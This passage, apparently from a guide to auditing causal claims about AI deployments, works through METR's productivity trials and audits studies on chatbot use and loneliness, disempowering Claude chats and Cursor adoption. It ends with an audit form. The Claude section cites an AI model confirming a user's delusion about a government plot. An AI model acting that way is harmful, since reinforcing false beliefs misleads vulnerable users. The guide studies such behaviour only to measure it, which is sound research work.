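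For rare behaviours, measuring changes in percentage points and in relative terms can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the rate of a harmful reply falls from 1% to 0.6% where a new model launches, and from 2% to 1.4% where the old one stays. The rate falls by 0.4 points with the new model and 0.6 points with the old one, so the new model appears to have raised it by 0.2 points. In relative terms, the rate falls by 40% with the new model and 30% with the old one, so the new model appears to have lowered it. Parallel trends can't hold on both scales here, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the rates.

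Change.org had also tested the tool on some of its users for 26 weeks before the launch. Corpus and colleagues had to discard those weeks because they didn't know which users had the tool. If the company chose those users at random and recorded who they were, that test would be better evidence than the staggered launch.

### When people refuse to work without AI

Randomising access to AI is getting harder because people don't want to give it up. METR (2026) describes how this undermined its research. From a trial in early 2025, METR had estimated that AI slowed experienced developers by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). A second trial began that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each.

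This time, AI appeared to cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable, partly because more developers refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI. Lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

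Suppose developers have 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developers leave half of those 30 out of a perfectly randomised trial, the trial's estimate will be about 15%, and if they leave out all 30 it will be 5%. Each estimate is correct for the submitted tasks but too low for the developers' work as a whole.

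Some developers also failed to finish tasks after METR had told them not to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than holding tasks back, because it biases the comparison even for the tasks in the trial. If people abandon the slowest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unequal compliance among the threats to a nominally randomised trial. Developers who left an agent running while they did something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

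METR thinks that developers probably gain more from AI than the trial suggests, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports a speedup of about 20% after an attempt to account for the missing tasks and developers, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The inputs were deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, so the 20% shows how large a speedup selection could have hidden and is not a best guess.

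Every remedy METR considers has a drawback. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might improve compliance, but they would cover less ordinary work. Set tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would prevent them from holding back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join and the estimate would be less precise.

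Most audits of deployment logs are meant to answer an easier question, whether a new model is better than an old one, and users have an AI assistant either way. A vendor could assign the default model at random and let people switch. Few users would have a reason to refuse, and the vendor could estimate the effect of use from the effect of assignment, as in the Alibaba study. But access changed only about 23% of the work at Alibaba. With a default that weak, the vendor would need about 19 times (1 ÷ 0.23²) as many users as in a trial where everyone kept the model they were given.

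## Three published claims taken through the audit

Three recent papers make the kind of claim an auditor might have to check. One links heavy chatbot use to loneliness, another reports a rise in potentially disempowering chats with Claude, and a third estimates what happens to open-source projects that adopt the coding tool Cursor. None of the papers used the roadmap, so these audits test whether it adds anything to careful work. Each audit covers, in order, the claim, the estimand it needs, whether the data identify that estimand, the estimator, the sensitivity analysis, and the strongest statement the evidence supports.

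### Heavy chatbot use and loneliness

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less socialising. In the first of two studies, the researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. The second was a four-week trial with 981 participants, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. A revised version of that paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes for loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and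 problematic use.

Phang and colleagues write "correlates" and "associated", which is accurate. But half their evidence comes from a randomised trial, so readers may well take the finding to be causal.

The causal claim would be that more time with a chatbot makes people lonelier. One estimand for it is

E[Y(30)] − E[Y(5)]

where Y(m) is a person's loneliness after four weeks of using the chatbot for m minutes a day. Even this leaves something open, because the other 25 minutes might go to television or to friends. A target trial would have to say which, or let people decide and call the result the effect of a time limit.

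The trial doesn't identify this effect because participants decided for themselves how long to chat. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, each combining an interface (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Randomisation therefore supports a causal comparison of voice with text, but not of heavy users with light users. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks changed participants' loneliness.

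Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. 404 Media describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. Higher chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more chatbot use later. Dunigan Folk, one of the study's authors, called the effects small and similar in size, but warned against calling this a "spiral", since other things in people's lives could be changing too. If loneliness and use affect each other from week to week, adjusting for loneliness at the start isn't enough. The ritodrine infusions posed the same problem, because a patient's condition could change the next dose.

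The agreement between the platform data and the trial adds little evidence, because both compare people who chose to use ChatGPT a lot with people who didn't, and the same hidden factors could produce both results. The platform comparison has further weaknesses. Its "power users" had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and the survey reached only people who answered a pop-up on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Even so, power users' answers differed only slightly from those of randomly chosen voice users.

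For the estimate, Fang and colleagues regressed each outcome on daily time. In a related result, Phang and colleagues report that voice went with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration", whereas the revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Controlling for usage duration can easily undo the randomisation, because duration comes after the assignment and voice may change it. In this invented example, voice has no effect on loneliness but makes chatting pleasant enough that some people become heavy users.

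| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50, of whom 80% are lonely | 75, of whom 60% are lonely |
| Light users | 50, of whom 20% are lonely | 25, of whom 20% are lonely |
| All participants | 100, of whom 50% are lonely | 100, of whom 50% are lonely |

Adjusting for heavy use makes voice appear to cut loneliness by 12.5 points, because the additional heavy users in the voice group are mostly people who weren't lonely to begin with. A similar bias may explain the difference between the two reports, but so could chance.

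Treating voice as a nudge to chat for longer, as Ni and colleagues did with access to the tool at Alibaba, probably would not support the claim about time. It would require voice to affect loneliness only through time spent chatting, which is hard to believe because voice also changes how the chatbot sounds.

Neither version of the trial paper includes a calculation of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. The calculation for expert users in the router example would work here too, with shyness, free time or living alone as the hidden factor.

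Other trials have compared chatbots with other activities. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 first-year students texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who texted a person were less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games for three weeks. Afterwards, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the control group had kept playing.

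These trials make it less likely that using a chatbot for a few weeks makes the average person dependent on it. They don't settle what happens to heavy users, who are a small, self-selected group. People who seek comfort from a chatbot may also respond differently from people assigned to use one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) makes that distinction in its title. Its experiment used conditions similar to Fang and colleagues'. Emotional support took up 43.1% of conversations when researchers assigned personal topics and 9.6% when participants chose their own. Assigning topics changes what people talk about, so an absence of detectable effects on loneliness isn't just because participants ignored their instructions.

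At most, the evidence shows that, among 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, those who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, and that the trial detected no effect of voice or topic. The most useful addition would be an experiment that changes how much time people spend using ChatGPT. OpenAI could offer a random half of its heaviest users a daily limit that they can switch off, then ask both halves about loneliness a month later. The analysis would include everyone in both halves, whether or not they kept the limit.

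### Potentially disempowering chats with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied chats that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what the user's own values are or what happened next. The most common severe form, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of about 1.5 million consumer chats from 12 to 19 December 2025. An example is Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. The abstract also reports that disempowerment potential has become more common over time, which is a separate claim based on different data.

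The December rate is descriptive. Its estimand is the share of all of that week's consumer Claude.ai chats that a careful reader would call severe. The sample was random, so the sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way.

Whether the data identify this rate depends almost entirely on the labels. One Claude model screened out chats that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,233. If the stronger model had wrongly rated 1% of those as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the 1,140 or so that the reported rate corresponds to.

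To validate the ratings, a human labelled 50 chats on seven scales. The model matched the human label 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement for sorting chats into rough levels, but 50 chats are too few to show that false alarms are rarer than 1%. Showing that would take about 300 chats that aren't severe, rated without a single false alarm. The first model also missed some cases, screening out about 12% of the moderate or severe ones in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues say their approach doesn't provide high-precision estimates.

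Sharma and colleagues also looked at single conversations and didn't follow users, so their rate doesn't show how many people were affected. At a rate of 0.076%, 100,000 chats from 10,000 people would include 76 severe ones. Those could involve 76 people or one person in a prolonged crisis, and a safety team would respond very differently to each.

The evidence for the rise comes from a different dataset because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these interactions, rising sharply around June 2025. The same AI model scored every month's interactions, so a change of classifier can't explain the increase.

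"Disempowerment potential is rising" could refer to at least three estimands:

| Estimand | Do the data identify it? |
|---|---|
| Change in the rate among rated chats | Yes, apart from labelling errors |
| Change in the rate among all chats | Only if flagged chats stayed as likely to get a rating, relative to other chats |
| Effect of releasing Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | No |

The second estimand is probably what most readers have in mind. Sharma and colleagues explain that rated chats could mislead because, as models improve, fewer people complain about failed tasks, so other kinds of chat make up more of the ratings. In an invented example, a service has a million chats a month. Of these, 10,000 have disempowerment potential, and users rate 2% of them. Another 200,000 are failures, and users rate 3% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Chats with disempowerment potential then make up 2.0%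 of rated chats. If a better model cuts the failures to 50,000, this share rises to 3.1%, although the number of chats with disempowerment potential is still 10,000.

The relation between the two rates is simple enough to check:

odds among rated chats = odds among all chats × (rating rate for flagged chats ÷ rating rate for other chats)

If the odds double among rated chats, a doubling of the ratio in brackets would explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues list rival explanations but don't calculate how much this ratio would have to change. Anthropic could measure the ratio for late 2025, when the rated chats and the random sample overlap. One measurement wouldn't show how the ratio changed over the year, but it would show how good a guide the rated chats are.

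Sharma and colleagues checked whether the mix of topics had shifted. Topics such as relationships became more common, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. The people discussing relationships may have changed, or they may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling. The appendix also reports that a topic's rate tended to be high in months when the topic was popular, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. This adds little, since any two series that rise over the same 14 months will correlate strongly. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the correlation shows what users prefer.

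The third estimand concerns the cause of the sharp rise, which came at about the time Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The paper says the data don't support blaming any particular model version. It adds that the release alone can't fully explain the rise, which took months instead of happening all at once at release. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but people may also take months to discover what a new model will go along with.

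By December, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together handled only about 0.6% of chats, so the December sample can't help. Replay would help only partly, because in most of the conversations with reality distortion, the distortion grew over many turns as users built on what Claude had confirmed.

The strongest claim the data support about the level is that an AI classifier found severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 consumer chats in one week of December 2025. The strongest one about the trend is that chats with disempowerment potential became, for unknown reasons, a larger share of the chats that users rated. To strengthen the claim of a rise, Anthropic should score a random sample of all chats every month and keep the counts for each model version. It could still delete the chats on the usual schedule.

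### Projects that adopt Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explicitly claims that adopting Cursor causes open-source projects to produce code much faster for a short time, and causes lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from software that checks code for likely problems. On average over the months after adoption, projects added 28.6% more lines of code than they would have without Cursor, while warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%. The gain in speed was significant only in the first two months.

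The estimand is the average effect of adopting Cursor on the projects that adopted it, over the months after adoption. The treatment is adding a Cursor configuration file to the project's public records, which He and colleagues use to date adoption. They found 806 such projects with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. A file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not that everyone used it or kept using it. The comparison is with ordinary practice, which often includes other AI tools, so these figures don't measure the effect of using AI compared with using none.

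The design is difference-in-differences, which assumes that adopters and comparison projects would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted. He and colleagues built a model to predict adoption from age, activity and recent growth, then matched each adopter to three similar comparison projects in the same programming language. The model ranked a random adopter above a random non-adopter 83 to 91% of the time. They call this strong performance, but it is also a reason for caution, because it means that adopters were quite different from most other projects.

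Some of that difference remained after matching. Before adoption, the average adopter had 1,076 pull requests, compared with 266 for the average comparison project. This gap passes the usual test of balance, which divides it by the spread between projects, but only because a few very large projects make the spread about 5,100. The method removes lasting differences in size, but not differences in how fast projects were about to grow.

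The hardest question is why a team adopted Cursor in a particular month. Teams often adopt new tools when they start something big. Suppose a project grows by 1,000 lines a month until its developers decide to rebuild it, and they install Cursor the same week. They would have written 3,000 lines that month without Cursor, and they write 3,300 with it. Cursor's true effect is a 10% increase, but a comparison with projects that kept to their usual pace gives 230%. The burst of code would fade when the rebuild ended, but the project would stay larger and more complicated. He et al. found much the same pattern.

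They tested whether adopters and comparison projects had already diverged between six and two months before adoption, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring about slow trends, but the test can't detect a decision made in the month of adoption. They concede in the appendix that information on GitHub probably doesn't drive these decisions and only partly captures their causes.

For the main estimates, He and colleagues fitted a regression to project-months without Cursor and used it to predict what adopters would have done without the tool. The appendix compares this estimator with two others. Asterisks mark results that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

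| Outcome | Main estimator | Older regression method | Separate estimate for each month's adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | +3% | +18%* | −1% |
| Lines added | +29%* | +83%* | +54%* |
| Warnings | +30%* | +18%* | −10% |
| Code complexity | +42%* | +26%* | −4% |

Projects added more code under all three methods, but the last method shows no clear change in quality. He et al. suggest that it may lack statistical power because some monthly groups are small. But low power doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference, because the method's 95% interval for complexity runs from about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 42%.

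Their other suggestion is more worrying for the claim. The first two estimators adjust for each project's size, contributors, stars and reported issues in the same month as the outcome, including months after adoption. Cursor can change all of these, most obviously size. The third adjusts only for what came before adoption, as the adjustment rule requires. The main estimate of the effect on complexity may therefore leave out whatever part comes simply from having more code, and the adjustment could also add bias in either direction. He and colleagues say that researchers disagree about when such adjustments help. They ask readers to treat the findings on quality with caution, but the abstract doesn't include that warning.

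An auditor should also ask for a single figure for the increase in complexity. The paper's results section reports a 9% increase from a further model that holds code size and recent trends fixed, but the discussion section puts the increase at 25%.

He and colleagues ran many robustness checks, including separate analyses of projects that used only Cursor and projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code. The effects on quality were larger among the heavier users, and they take this as support for a causal interpretation. But a team in the middle of a rebuild would probably also use Cursor more. Another check keeps only the months after adoption in which someone edited the Cursor file. Every such month contains at least one commit by definition, so we should expect these months to look productive.

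None of these checks measures how large a failure of parallel trends would undo the findings. Shifting the confidence intervals gives a rough answer. The lower limit for lines added is only about 4%, so the result would lose significance if adopters had been about to write 4% more code anyway. The main estimate for complexity could remain significant even if complexity had been about to rise by up to about 27% anyway. To judge whether such increases are plausible, one could run the same analysis on projects that added the configuration file of a tool that can't write new code, such as a formatter. If those projects also show a burst of new code and rising complexity, the timing of adoption is probably responsible.

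The evidence supports the claim that projects which adopted Cursor added more code over the next two months than similar projects did. The evidence on quality is weaker, because the three estimators give conflicting results on whether warnings and complexity rose. It also doesn't establish how much of any change Cursor caused. The best addition would be an experiment that randomizes when projects get access. Cursor's maker could invite open-source projects to apply for free access and admit them in random order over several months. Projects still waiting would be just as keen to start as those already admitted, which we can't assume of the comparison projects in the present study.

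### A one-page audit form

The form turns the weak points of these three claims into questions. Auditors usually already know the result of a published claim, so it is better for a colleague to fill in the middle column of lines 3 to 9 after seeing only the methods and the wording of the claim, with the figures removed.

| Line | What to write down | When to narrow or reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
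| 1. Claim | The exact words, from both the abstract and the results | The abstract drops a limit that the results state, such as "among rated chats" |
| 2. Type | Descriptive, predictive or causal | The evidence is descriptive and the wording is causal |
| 3. Estimand | Unit, population, period, alternatives, outcome and summary measure | Two readers could fill this in differently |
| 4. Assignment | Who or what decided the treatment, and why at that time | The researchers randomised something other than the treatment in the claim |
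| 5. Adjustment | Every variable adjusted for, and when it was recorded | The treatment could have changed one of them |
| 6. Overlap | How easily a model can tell the groups apart, and how they differ after matching | Some cases have no counterpart in the other group |
| 7. Missing records | How a record got into the data, and whether that changed over time | Entry depends on the outcome and nobody measured how much |
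| 8. Labels | Who or what scored the outcome, and the number of human checks | Plausible false alarms could produce most of the cases |
| 9. Hidden bias | A named factor, and the largest bias it could plausibly cause | Nobody can defend a limit |
| 10. Estimates | The main result and those from other reasonable estimators | They disagree by more than chance would explain |
| 11. Threshold | The bias that would overturn the result | It is smaller than the limit on line 9 |
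| 12. Verdict | The strongest sentence that lines 1 to 11 allow | The sentence no longer supports the decision at hand |
| 13. Next step | The one logged field or experiment that would help most | The vendor could supply it cheaply and refuses |
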